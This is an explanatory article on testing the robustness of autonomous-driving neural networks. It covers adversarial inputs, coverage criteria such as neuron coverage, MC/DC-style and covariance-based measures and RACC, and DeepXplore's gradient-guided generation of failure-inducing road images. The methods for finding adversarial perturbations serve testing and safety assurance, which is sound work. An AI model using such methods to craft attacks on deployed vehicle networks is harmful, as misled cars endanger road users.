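# Robustness of neural networks in autonomous driving: test coverage, adversarial inputs and safety assurance

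## Why a driving network's robustness has to be demonstrated

A self-driving car can steer, brake and accelerate without a person for at least part of a trip. Neural networks, which are large mathematical functions that engineers fit to examples instead of writing out as rules, do much of this work. They pick out pedestrians and traffic lights in camera images, predict where other cars will go, and in some designs also produce the steering command. A network is robust if its output stays acceptable when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as a darker sky or a sticker on a sign. Researchers test robustness mainly by measuring test coverage, an idea from software engineering, and by searching for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered so that the network gets them wrong but a person would still judge them correctly.

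### What a network computes

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, and a neuron is just a small calculation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, write this for neuron $l$ of layer $k$ as

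$$u_{k,l} = b_{k,l} + \sum_{h} w_{k-1,h,l}\, v_{k-1,h}, \qquad v_{k,l} = \max(0,\, u_{k,l}).$$

Here $v_{k-1,h}$ is the output of neuron $h$ in the previous layer, $w$ is the weight on the connection and $b$ is the bias. The function $\max(0,u)$, known as ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The result $v_{k,l}$ is the neuron's activation.

In a toy example, two inputs feed three neurons, all biases are zero, and the weights from the second input are 1, −2 and 1. When the inputs are (0, 1), the first contributes nothing, so the neurons' totals are 1, −2 and 1, and their activations are 1, 0 and 1. The middle neuron is off, so it has no effect on later layers. The next layer repeats the arithmetic on these three activations. In a camera network, the inputs are pixel values, and the last layer produces either a score for each possible label, with the highest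 score determining the label chosen, or a number such as a steering angle.

Engineers don't choose a driving network's weights by hand. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016) describes DAVE-2, a network that NVIDIA trained on less than a hundred hours of human driving. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's steering command and the human driver's. The network had nine layers, about 27 million connections and 250,000 parameters. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered the car about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another, although no one had programmed in what the edge of a road looks like. The paper ends by listing work still to be done, including methods to verify the network's robustness.

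### Where networks sit in the car

DAVE-2 mapped camera images directly to steering. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the older arrangement, a pipeline of modules. Perception detects objects and estimates their positions and speeds, and prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. Planning follows, and control turns the plan into steering and braking. Any of these modules may contain neural networks. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) credit the pipeline with clear objectives and fairly interpretable failures. Its weakness is in the connections between modules, since a perception module can score well on detection measures that have little to do with planning a safe path. An end-to-end system avoids this by training all its parts for the final driving behaviour, usually a trajectory (a planned path over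 the next few seconds).

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are all developing end-to-end networks, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses separate modules but trains them together, so its system is also end-to-end in that sense, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, a second that interprets unusual scenes, and a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates trajectories. The modules matter for testing because engineers who know what objects are in a scene can check whether the fusion component found them. With a single network from pixels to trajectory, they may have only the trajectory to check.

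### Accuracy on average, robustness at a point

The usual score for a trained network is its accuracy on a test set of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with known right answers $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the network $f$ is right and 0 when it is wrong. The score estimates how often $f$ will be right on inputs drawn at random from the same distribution as the test set.

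Local robustness is a property at one input $x$, for a stated distance $\varepsilon$. If $f$ labels $x$ correctly, it is locally robust there when

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

A common choice of distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. For a network that outputs a steering angle, exact equality is too strict, so the condition becomes $|f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta$ for some tolerance $\delta$.

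High accuracy does not give local robustness. Suppose a network is right on all 10,000 images of a test set, and suppose that next to each of them, one shade away in a few pixels, lies an image on which it is wrong. Accuracy is 100% and local robustness fails at every test image. The accuracy formula contains only the 10,000 points, so nothing about their neighbours can move it. (The converse fails too. A network that outputs "straight ahead" for every image is perfectly robust and cannot drive.)

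More random testing barely helps. A small image with 10,000 pixel values, each free to go up one shade, down one shade or stay put, has $3^{10{,}000}$ neighbours. If one in a billion of them causes an error, a tester who tries 10,000 at random has about one chance in 100,000 of hitting any. An attacker does not draw at random. The tester estimates an average over the neighbourhood, while the attacker looks for a maximum:

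$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(x') \ne y]\big] = 10^{-9}, \qquad \max_{x'}\, \mathbf{1}[f(x') \ne y] = 1.$$

Both statements describe the same network. Whether the second number matters depends on how hard the maximum is to find. For neural networks it is often not hard, because a search can use the network's weights as a guide.

A small change in lighting can make a driving network steer the wrong way. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) shows a road image for which a network on the DAVE-2 platform correctly steered left. On a slightly darker version of the same image, the network steered right, into the guardrail.

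### Accident and attack

A failure caused by slightly dimmer light is a matter of safety, which concerns accidental harm. Security concerns deliberate harm and requires different evidence. For safety, engineers need to estimate how often failure-causing inputs occur on the roads where the car drives. Most engineers could accept a defect that would produce a wrong output once in a billion years of traffic. That frequency is nearly irrelevant to security, which depends on whether such an input exists and whether an attacker can find it and get it in front of the camera.

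Pei and colleagues describe two accidents of the first sort: a Google car hit a bus that it had wrongly predicted would yield, and a Tesla on Autopilot hit a trailer because the system failed to recognise its white side against a bright sky. Neither company's test set had contained the case. An attacker who knows about such a defect can also exploit it. But some attacks don't require a defect in the network. An attacker who wants cars to run a stop sign can saw the sign off its post, and local robustness in the network won't help with that.

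### The argument for demonstration

The case for demanding evidence of robustness, rather than presuming it, runs as follows.

1. A wrong output from a driving network can kill someone.
2. No complete written specification exists of what the network should output.
3. Nobody can read the network's behaviour from its code.
4. Good average accuracy leaves robustness open.
5. So whoever puts the network on the road needs evidence of its robustness from some other source, such as targeted tests, mathematical proof or a driving record.

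A wrong output from one network (a model-level failure) does not always become a wrong action by the vehicle (a system-level failure). Later frames may correct a missed detection before the car reaches the object. Still, people have died in crashes of partly automated cars. In June 2026 a Tesla reportedly using driver assistance struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation, one of nearly 50 such special investigations into incidents involving Teslas since 2016. An open investigation does not prove that a network failed. If a network does fail, humans can do less about it in some newer cars. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which lacks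 a conventional steering wheel and brake pedal, and NHTSA opened an audit of the process and data behind Tesla's own certification of the car, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

The second of the four premises is the most fundamental. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, which examines the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) ask how recognising a pedestrian could be specified. People recognise pedestrians partly from examples, and rules capture the category only in part. Developers therefore give the network a training set instead of a specification, but a training set is always incomplete and may contain few of the rare cases that matter for safety. Partial specifications are possible. For example, if no pedestrian is over nine feet tall, any detection of a taller one is a false alarm. According to the count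 in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), about half of the standard's verification and testing methods cannot be used without a specification, even if engineers can interpret the implementation.

The third premise is that engineers usually cannot tell how a network will behave by inspecting it. A programmer can read an ordinary program and see under what condition it brakes, but in a network that information is spread over hundreds of thousands of weights or far more. Salay and colleagues add that retraining on a slightly different training set can rearrange any internal structure an engineer had identified.

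A separate system that catches a driving network's mistakes makes the car less dependent on that network, but it does not remove the need to demonstrate robustness. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an onboard layer that acts as a backstop by checking every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer AI-based, so the premises also apply to whatever part of it is learned, and a trajectory check can only be as good as its information about where pedestrians are. Waymo also has a commercial interest here because, as Axios points out, a demand for years of evidence favours the company that has years of driving behind it. That is a fair reason to discount Waymo's verdict on its rivals, but none of the premises depends on Waymo.

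### What code coverage measures

Ordinary programs need evidence too, and programmers have long measured how much of a program their tests run. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that run in at least one test. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur in at least one test. Suppose a program's only rule is to brake if an obstacle is closer than 20 metres. A single test with an obstacle at 10 metres runs every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. But it produces only one of the decision's two outcomes, so branch coverage is 50%. A second test with the obstacle at 50 metres raises branch coverage to 100%.

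Low coverage is informative because code that no test has run could do anything. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), writing on Google's testing blog, recommend using coverage data to assess risk and find gaps in testing. High coverage is much less informative. Google's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives a short program that calls a function whose result can be success, a fatal error or a recoverable error. The program handles the fatal error but mistakenly treats the recoverable error as success. Two tests, one for the fatal error and one for success, reach 100% coverage and miss the bug, because a coverage tool cannot count the missing lines that should have handled the recoverable error. Ivanković (2014) notes that some people consider coverage measurement harmful because it gives a false sense of security.

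Code coverage can't even find the gaps in a neural network's tests. The program that runs a network is a loop that multiplies, adds and applies the activation function, layer after layer, and the same lines run whatever the image shows. Branch coverage has the same problem. In the toy example above, the single input (0, 1) produced both a positive and a negative total, so it took both branches of the ReLU. Pei and colleagues found that for most of the networks they tested, one randomly picked input ran 100% of the code, while fewer than 10% of the neurons had an output above the chosen threshold. They proposed replacing code coverage with this share of neurons, which they called neuron coverage. A network distinguishes a pedestrian from an empty road through its weights and activations, which code coverage doesn't measure.

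### Who decides what the right answer was

A test needs a way to decide whether the output was right, which testers call the test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. For a program that sorts numbers, the oracle simply checks that the output is in order and that nothing is missing. For a photograph of a road, no formula gives the right steering angle, and usually a range of angles would do. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to judge the output, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, by Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), describes collecting such judgements as costly and labour-intensive. Pei and colleagues' tool produced on average one error-revealing input within a second on a laptop, which is faster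 than a labelling team can work.

One way to find mistakes in a driving network is to run several networks on the same image and compare their outputs. If one steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong. This method cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share.

Local robustness offers another solution because it provides its own oracle. If $x'$ is so close to $x$ that a driver would see the same road, the right answer for $x$ is also right for $x'$, so nobody has to label the new image. This is an example of a metamorphic relation, a rule about how outputs on related inputs should compare. Such rules can also cover changes larger than tiny pixel differences. For example, mirroring the image of the road should roughly mirror the steering. But the rules become less reliable as the changes get larger. A slightly darker road calls for the same steering, but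 thick fog may call for a lower speed, and a tester who expects no change would then record a correct response as a failure.

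## How coverage of a neural network is measured

An oracle settles whether the output on one test was right. Testers also need to know how much of the network's behaviour their tests have reached and when they can stop. For that they use a coverage criterion, a rule that lists things a test suite must exercise. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, put such rules for neural networks into one general form. Choose a set of units $U$ inside the network and a rule $s$ that scores each unit on a test suite $T$. Coverage is the average score:

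$$\mathrm{cov}(T) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} s(u, T).$$

Statement coverage fits this form, with statements as the units and a score of 1 or 0 for each. A network has no obvious equivalent of a statement, so researchers have proposed dozens of different units.

### Neuron coverage by hand

The simplest unit is a single neuron. Write $\phi(x,n)$ for the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, $N$ for the set of neurons and $t$ for a threshold. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds the threshold on at least one test:

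$$\mathrm{NC}_t(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \phi(x,n) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

Sun and colleagues add a second layer of three neurons to the single three-neuron layer of the previous section's toy network. Neurons n1 to n3 form the first layer and n4 to n6 the second. The table gives each neuron's total on three inputs, before ReLU turns negative totals into activations of 0.

| Input | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 | n5 | n6 |
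|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 | 12 | 8 |
| Largest activation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 12 | 8 |

At a threshold of 0, the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, 1) together cover every neuron except n2, so coverage is 5/6, or 83%. Adding (0, −1) covers n2 and brings coverage to 100%. If the tester instead chooses a threshold of 1.5, coverage for the same three tests on the same network falls to 4/6, or 67%, because only n2, n4, n5 and n6 ever exceed it.

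With a low threshold, a few ordinary training inputs can also reach 100% coverage, as Sun and colleagues point out. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) describe two further problems with the original version of the measure, which Pei and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. It applies one threshold to all neurons, although some have small activations on every input and others have large ones. It also rescales the activations in each layer separately for each input, so that the largest becomes 1 and the smallest 0. In the table, n4 has an activation of 0.8 on the input (0.1, 0), where the largest in its layer is 1.2, so its rescaled value is 0.67. On (0, 1) its activation is 3 and the largest is 8, so its rescaled value is 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, n4 therefore counts as activated on the first input but not on the second, where its original activation is larger.

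### Dividing up each neuron's range

Ma and colleagues replaced the common threshold with limits specific to each neuron. They ran the whole training set through the network and recorded the lowest and highest output of every neuron, $\text{low}_n$ and $\text{high}_n$. They then cut the range between these limits into $k$ equal sections $S^n_1, \dots, S^n_k$. The $k$-multisection coverage is the share of all sections that some test reaches:

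$$\mathrm{KMNC}(T,k) = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{i : \phi(x,n) \in S^n_i \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{k\,|N|}.$$

Suppose that n5 ranged from 0 to 10 in training and that this range is split into $k = 5$ equal sections. Its activations on the three inputs are 1.2, 0 and 12. The first two fall in the lowest section and the third lies outside the range, so only one of n5's five sections is covered. Under ordinary neuron coverage with a threshold of 0, n5 counts as covered after the first input.

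The activation of 12 counts towards a separate measure, boundary coverage, which concerns outputs that never occurred in training. Let $N^{+}$ be the neurons that some test pushes above $\text{high}_n$, and $N^{-}$ those that some test pushes below $\text{low}_n$. Then

$$\mathrm{NBC}(T) = \frac{|N^{+}| + |N^{-}|}{2|N|}, \qquad \mathrm{SNAC}(T) = \frac{|N^{+}|}{|N|}.$$

Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only values above a neuron's upper limit. This makes sense for networks that use ReLU, because a neuron that was off for even one training image has a lower limit of 0, and no input can bring its output below 0. If both limits are counted, half of the boundary targets may therefore be impossible to reach, and 50% could be the highest score any test suite can get.

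Top-$k$ coverage does without limits altogether. It is the share of neurons that have ranked among the $k$ most active in their layer on at least one test:

$$\mathrm{TKNC}(T,k) = \frac{\big|\bigcup_{x \in T}\bigcup_{i} \mathrm{top}_k(x,i)\big|}{|N|},$$

where $\mathrm{top}_k(x,i)$ is the set of the $k$ most active neurons in layer $i$. A related measure counts the distinct patterns that these top neurons form across all layers.

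The scores depend heavily on the settings. On LeNet-4, a 148-neuron network that reads handwritten digits, Ma and colleagues measured 70.4% multisection coverage for the standard 10,000 test images with $k = 1{,}000$, and 39.7% with $k = 10{,}000$. Boundary coverage was 9.1% and top-1 coverage was 62.2%. On VGG-19, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, they used 5,000 test images and measured 13.5% multisection coverage with $k = 10{,}000$. Each image gives a neuron only one output, so 5,000 images can reach at most half of its 10,000 sections. On large networks, the pattern count also depends mostly on the number of images. The 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 different top-1 patterns on VGG-19.

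### A rule from aviation

All of these measures treat neurons one at a time or rank them within a layer, and none records whether a neuron affected the next layer. Aviation engineers addressed a similar problem in ordinary code with modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which the airborne-software standard DO-178C requires for the most critical functions. Under MC/DC, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

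The rule "brake if an obstacle is near or the light is red, provided the car is moving" has the same logical form as an example from Sun and colleagues, and four tests are enough for it.

| Obstacle near | Light red | Car moving | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |

The top two rows include both values of every condition and both outcomes, but all three conditions change between them, so they don't show which one affected the decision. With the other two rows, each condition has a pair of tests in which only that condition changes, and the braking decision changes too. Only the obstacle differs between the second and third rows, only the light between the third and fourth, and only the motion between the first and fourth.

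Sun and colleagues treat a neuron in a network as the decision and the neurons that feed it from the previous layer as its conditions. The unit of coverage is a pair of connected neurons, and covering a pair takes two tests. Each neuron in the pair can either flip (go from on to off, or back) or change greatly in value without flipping, and the four combinations give four criteria.

| Criterion | Earlier layer | Later neuron |
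|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | the chosen neuron flips and no other does | flips |
| Value-sign | no neuron flips, but the chosen one changes in value | flips |
| Sign-value | the chosen neuron flips and no other does | changes greatly in value without flipping |
| Value-value | no neuron flips, but the chosen one changes in value | changes greatly in value without flipping |

The tester has to decide how large a change in value must be to count. Sun and colleagues used a factor of two for sign-value coverage and five for value-value coverage. They included changes in value because a tiny change to an image can change the network's answer, and counting only sign changes could miss how that happens.

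Sign-sign coverage for the toy network can be worked out by comparing the three test inputs in pairs. Between (0.1, 0) and (0, −1), n1 flips while n2 and n3 stay the same, if a total of exactly 0 counts as on. In the second layer, n4 and n6 flip, so these two tests cover the neuron pairs n1–n4 and n1–n6. The other two pairs of inputs each flip several first-layer neurons at once, so they cover nothing. Nine neuron pairs connect the two layers, so sign-sign coverage is 2/9, or 22%, for the same tests that had 100% neuron coverage at threshold 0.

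Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage at threshold zero, but not vice versa. A stronger criterion would require a test for every combination of on and off neurons, but a network of only 268 neurons has up to $2^{268}$ combinations, more than $10^{80}$. Sign-sign coverage is a workable compromise for small networks. The analogy with MC/DC in aviation is limited, however, because gaps in sign-sign coverage are harder to interpret. An MC/DC gap in a braking rule can show that no test has isolated the red light, whereas a sign-sign gap shows only that no test has isolated a neuron such as n2, whose meaning is unknown.

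### Surprise, paths and inputs

Another approach compares a test's activations as a whole with those that the training data produced. Guo and colleagues describe surprise adequacy, a score for how unusual a test's activations are. One version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, relative to the cloud's own spread. Surprise coverage divides the range of scores into $B$ equal buckets and takes the share that the tests fill:

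$$\mathrm{SC}(T) = \frac{|\{b : \text{some } x \in T \text{ has its surprise score in bucket } b\}|}{B}.$$

If surprise is divided into ten equal buckets from 0 to 10, a thousand clear-weather photographs that resemble the training set might all score below 2 and fill only two buckets, giving 20% coverage. A few pictures with snow or low sun could raise coverage more than another thousand clear-weather photographs, but so could a few pictures of random static. The tester also has to choose the top of the range, since surprise has no maximum.

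Path coverage follows activity through several layers. In DeepPath, another criterion in the survey by Guo and colleagues, a path picks one neuron from each of several consecutive layers, and a unit is a path together with the on or off state of every neuron along it. For the toy network, nine paths with four states each make 36 units, and the three tests cover 24 of them. The number of units grows very fast with depth, and three layers of 100 neurons contain a million paths and eight million units. Neuron path coverage (NPC) reduces the number by keeping only the neurons that contributed most to the network's decision. It finds them by tracing the output backwards through the layers, which requires full access to the weights.

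Input-domain criteria measure coverage of the network's inputs rather than its neurons. One of them, input distribution coverage, uses a separate network, a variational autoencoder, trained to compress images into a short list of numbers and reconstruct them from that list. The criterion treats these numbers as features of the scene, divides each number's range into intervals, and measures how many combinations of intervals the tests reach. A filter discards images that are unlike anything in the training data, so random static does not count. The method's weak point is the autoencoder, because the criterion cannot detect that tests miss a feature the autoencoder failed to learn. According to Guo and colleagues, existing input-domain criteria apply mostly to image classification, which leaves out networks that output a steering angle.

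### Neural Coverage

Most of the criteria so far require the tester to choose a setting, such as a cut-off or a number of sections. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) set out eight requirements for a criterion, one of which is that it have no settings to tune. It should also describe a neuron's continuous output precisely, account for correlations between neurons, and reflect both how the outputs in a layer are distributed and how densely they cluster. Finally, it should be able to use knowledge from the training data, run as matrix arithmetic on modern hardware, and update with little computation as new tests arrive.

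Their own criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), uses covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. For neurons $i$ and $j$ in the same layer, with outputs $o_i$ and $o_j$,

$$\varsigma_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[(o_i - \mathbb{E}[o_i])(o_j - \mathbb{E}[o_j])\big],$$

where the averages run over the test suite. When $i = j$ this is the neuron's variance, the average squared distance from its mean. NLC adds up the sizes of all the covariances in each layer, divides by the square of the number of neurons $m_l$ in that layer, and sums over layers:

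$$\mathrm{NLC}(T) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\varsigma_{ij}|.$$

Tests that produce widely spread outputs score highly. This measure distinguishes an output of 12 from an output of 2, whereas neuron coverage with a threshold of 1.5 counts both as "covered".

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC is not a coverage criterion at all. They show this with a single neuron, for which NLC is just the variance. Two tests give outputs of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is

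$$\frac{10^2 + (-10)^2}{2} = 100.$$

Now add two tests with outputs of +5 and −5. The mean is still 0, but the variance falls:

$$\frac{10^2 + (-10)^2 + 5^2 + (-5)^2}{4} = 62.5.$$

The larger suite contains every test in the smaller one, yet its score is 37.5% lower. Adding tests should never lower a coverage score. If $X \subseteq Y$, then the coverage of $X$ should be at most the coverage of $Y$, because $Y$ exercises everything that $X$ does. If adding a test can lower the score, teams have an incentive to discard good tests.

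Yuan and colleagues had anticipated the problem and proposed updating the score only when a new test raises it. With that fix, the result depends on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100 and the later tests change nothing. If +5 and −5 come first, the score reaches 25, and the other two tests raise it to a final 62.5. Because the same four tests can produce two different scores, an engineer comparing two test suites can't tell whether a higher score comes from better tests or a different order.

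NLC also has no upper bound. Statement coverage of 80% means that a fifth of the statements remain untested, but a team cannot tell how much remains untested from an NLC of 80, because nobody knows what the maximum would be. Yuan and colleagues anticipated this concern and said that developers should simply make the value as high as they can. That works for comparing one batch of generated tests with another, as Kim and colleagues accept, but it gives a team no target for deciding when to stop testing.

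The order effect is large enough to matter. Kim and colleagues fed the same test images to three networks in 20 random orders and compared the highest and lowest scores. The gap was between 0.84% and 4.22% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, and between 7.46% and 10.42% on the larger photographs of ImageNet. These gaps compare the extremes of 20 runs, so a typical difference would be smaller. But a tester who ran the suite once and saw a gain of 5% on ImageNet would not know whether the new tests had caused it.

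NLC's use of sums causes two further problems. First, two layers can have quite different patterns of correlation but the same total. Kim and colleagues compare two layers of three neurons in which every variance is 4. In one layer, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, and so do the second and third. In the other, the first and third have a covariance of 2 and the second is unrelated to either. NLC counts each covariance twice, as $\varsigma_{ij}$ and $\varsigma_{ji}$, so both layers add up to 16. Second, when NLC adds the layers together, one layer dominates the total. The last layer supplied over 89% of it in every network they examined. They suggest reporting each layer separately, although one test suite may then score higher than another on one layer and lower on a different layer.

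To tell such layers apart, Kim and colleagues suggest arranging the covariances in a matrix and taking its determinant, which is 56 for the chain and 48 for the other layer. They acknowledge that the score could still fall and would still have no maximum. They do not discuss that the determinant is zero whenever a suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons, or whenever any neuron stays off in every test. On a layer of 4,096 neurons, a suite of 4,000 varied tests would therefore score zero, the same as a suite of one test.

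Threshold-based measures have the properties that NLC lacks: a neuron that has passed its threshold stays covered, the order of the tests doesn't affect the score, and the score cannot exceed 100%. Nobody has yet found a practical measure that keeps these properties, works on continuous outputs and needs no settings, although Kim and colleagues think that measures based on volume might meet all these requirements.

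### Coverage of very large models

DAVE-2, the steering network from the previous section, had 250,000 parameters. Researchers now want to measure coverage on language models with 7 billion parameters, for which many criteria require too many computing resources. Ren and colleagues worked out the requirements of each criterion. Path coverage and criteria based on combinations of neurons are infeasible because their requirements grow exponentially. Sign-sign coverage compares every test with every other, and its requirements also grow with the square of the number of neurons. NLC stores a covariance for each pair of neurons in a layer, which comes to nearly 17 million numbers for a layer of 4,096 neurons.

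It is not obvious what counts as a neuron in these models. They are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and use a mechanism called attention to relate each token to the others. Ren and colleagues count the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts as neurons but leave out some intermediate quantities in attention. Another team could reasonably count different quantities and get a different coverage score from the same tests.

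Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, consider multisection and boundary coverage impractical at this scale, because both require each neuron's range of activation over the full training set. Ren and colleagues included both in a study of models with up to 7 billion parameters, but they used the training sets of particular tasks, such as 25,000 film reviews. Ranges measured on film reviews are a poor guide to what is normal for a model trained on much of the internet.

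The criteria that need less computation can be run on large models, but their scores are hard to use. Wei and colleagues tested three models of about 7 billion parameters with harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. Neuron coverage was between 0.99 and 1.00 from the start, so further tests could hardly raise it. NLC was about 4,900 on one model, 3,800 on another and 2,100 on the third. Adding reworded copies of existing requests to the suite for the model Vicuna lowered NLC by 3.88%, so the drop that Kim and colleagues derived for one neuron also happens in a model with billions of parameters.

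Wei and colleagues found that irrelevant tests raised coverage scores more than relevant ones. When they added harmless requests to one of their test suites, the average of five neuron-level criteria rose by 21.56%, compared with only 8.75% when they added the same number of new harmful requests. Harmless requests activate different neurons because their text is different, and these criteria do not separate differences that matter for safety from those that don't.

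RACC, the alternative from Wei and colleagues, measures coverage over a small set of directions in the model's internal activity. They start with 100 harmful requests, called the calibration set, and record the activations $h(x)$ in the model's middle layers. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, then yields 64 directions $v_j$. The score of a new request $x$ on direction $j$ is

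$$f_j(x) = v_j^{\top}(h(x) - \mu_0),$$

where $\mu_0$ is the average activation over the calibration set. The simplest of the six RACC criteria is neuron coverage with directions in place of neurons:

$$\mathrm{SFC}(T) = \frac{|\{j : f_j(x) > \epsilon \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{64}.$$

Two more measures carry over top-$k$ and multisection coverage in the same way. The remaining three concern combinations. One is the share of pairs of directions that are active together in at least one test. For the other two, Wei and colleagues sort the calibration requests into 32 clusters. They measure the share of clusters that the tests reach, and the share for which at least one test lies unusually far from the cluster's centre. All six measures are shares of a fixed list, so adding tests cannot lower them, the order of the tests does not matter, and they cannot exceed 100%.

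With RACC, the harmless requests raised the average score by 0.76% and the new harmful ones by 5.82%. Harmful requests should raise the score more, but the comparison somewhat favours RACC because the calibration requests came from the same collection as the new harmful ones. The results also depend on the settings. On the model Qwen, two of the six criteria stood at 0.99 and 1.00 before any tests were added, the same saturation that makes neuron coverage useless. Ten calibration requests were too few, although twenty largely restored the expected results.

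The calibration set determines what counts as covered, as thresholds and sections did in the older criteria. Wei and colleagues could use existing collections of harmful text sorted into dozens of categories. To apply the method to a driving network, engineers would first have to assemble a set of dangerous road scenes, and a hazard absent from those scenes would not lower the score.

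## How coverage guides the making of driving tests

Testers can use a coverage score to grade a finished test suite or, in coverage-guided testing, to decide which tests to make. The idea comes from fuzzing, a technique for ordinary software in which a tool alters inputs at random and keeps those that run new code. Pei and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in 2017 with DeepXplore, the tool for which they devised neuron coverage. Steering networks were among the first they tested.

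### The loop

Most coverage-guided tools for images work in roughly this way:

1. Choose a seed, such as a photograph from a real drive.
2. Change it, for example by darkening it.
3. Run the network on the new image and record the output and the activations.
4. Check the output against the test oracle. If the output is wrong, save the image as a failure.
5. If the image raised coverage, add it to the seeds, so that later changes build on it.
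6. Stop if coverage has reached a target or time has run out. Otherwise go back to step 1.

Steps 4 and 5 are separate decisions, so an image that the network handles correctly still joins the seeds if it activates a new neuron. Guo and colleagues state the underlying assumption that tests covering more of a network's behaviour are more likely to find an error.

In the toy network from the previous sections, the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, 1) activate every neuron except n2. Suppose the tool picks (0.1, 0) as its seed and changes the second number at random. If it tries (0.1, 0.1), n2's total is −0.2, so coverage doesn't change and the tool drops the input. If it tries (0.1, −0.1), the total is 0.2, so coverage rises from 83% to 100% and the tool adds the input to the seeds. After that, neuron coverage cannot rise, so the tool keeps no more inputs at step 5 and the loop becomes random testing.

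### DeepXplore: networks that check each other

DeepXplore replaces the random change in step 2 with one calculated from the gradient, which lists how much a small increase in each input value would raise or lower a chosen quantity. In the toy network, n2's total is −2 times the second input, so its gradient is (0, −2). Adding a tenth of this gradient to the seed (0.1, 0) gives (0.1, −0.2), which activates n2 at the first attempt.

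The quantity that DeepXplore raises has two parts, because the tool looks for disagreement between networks as well as for new neurons. It starts from a seed $x$ that all the networks assign to the same class $c$, picks one network $j$ and one neuron $m$ that no test has activated yet, and maximises

$$\sum_{k \ne j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2\, a_m(x).$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$, and $a_m(x)$ is the output of the chosen neuron. The sum keeps the other networks at their original prediction, the second term pushes network $j$ away from it, and the third activates the neuron. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the three terms. The tool changes the image in small steps along the gradient until network $j$ predicts a different class from the others. It then saves the image, updates its record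 of covered neurons and moves on to another seed.

On its own, this procedure would produce speckled images that no camera could take, so Pei and colleagues restrict the changes. One restriction imitates a change in lighting by requiring every pixel to change by the same amount, so the gradient determines only whether the image gets brighter or darker. Another confines the changes to one small rectangle, as if something were blocking part of the lens, and a third allows only scattered black specks, which imitate dirt.

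For driving, they trained three variants of the DAVE-2 design on about 101,000 road images that Udacity, an online school, had released for a self-driving competition. The networks' mean squared error on the test images was below 0.001. Yet with lighting changes alone, 2,000 seeds yielded 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements for the three networks. (The objective above is for classifiers, whereas these networks output an angle, so the counts depend on how far apart two angles must be to count as a disagreement.)

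DeepXplore needed only 12 seeds and 10 to 12 seconds to bring each driving network to 100% neuron coverage, excluding the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. Full neuron coverage is therefore a poor stopping rule, because a team that stopped there would have finished testing in seconds and left almost all of the 2,000 seeds unused.

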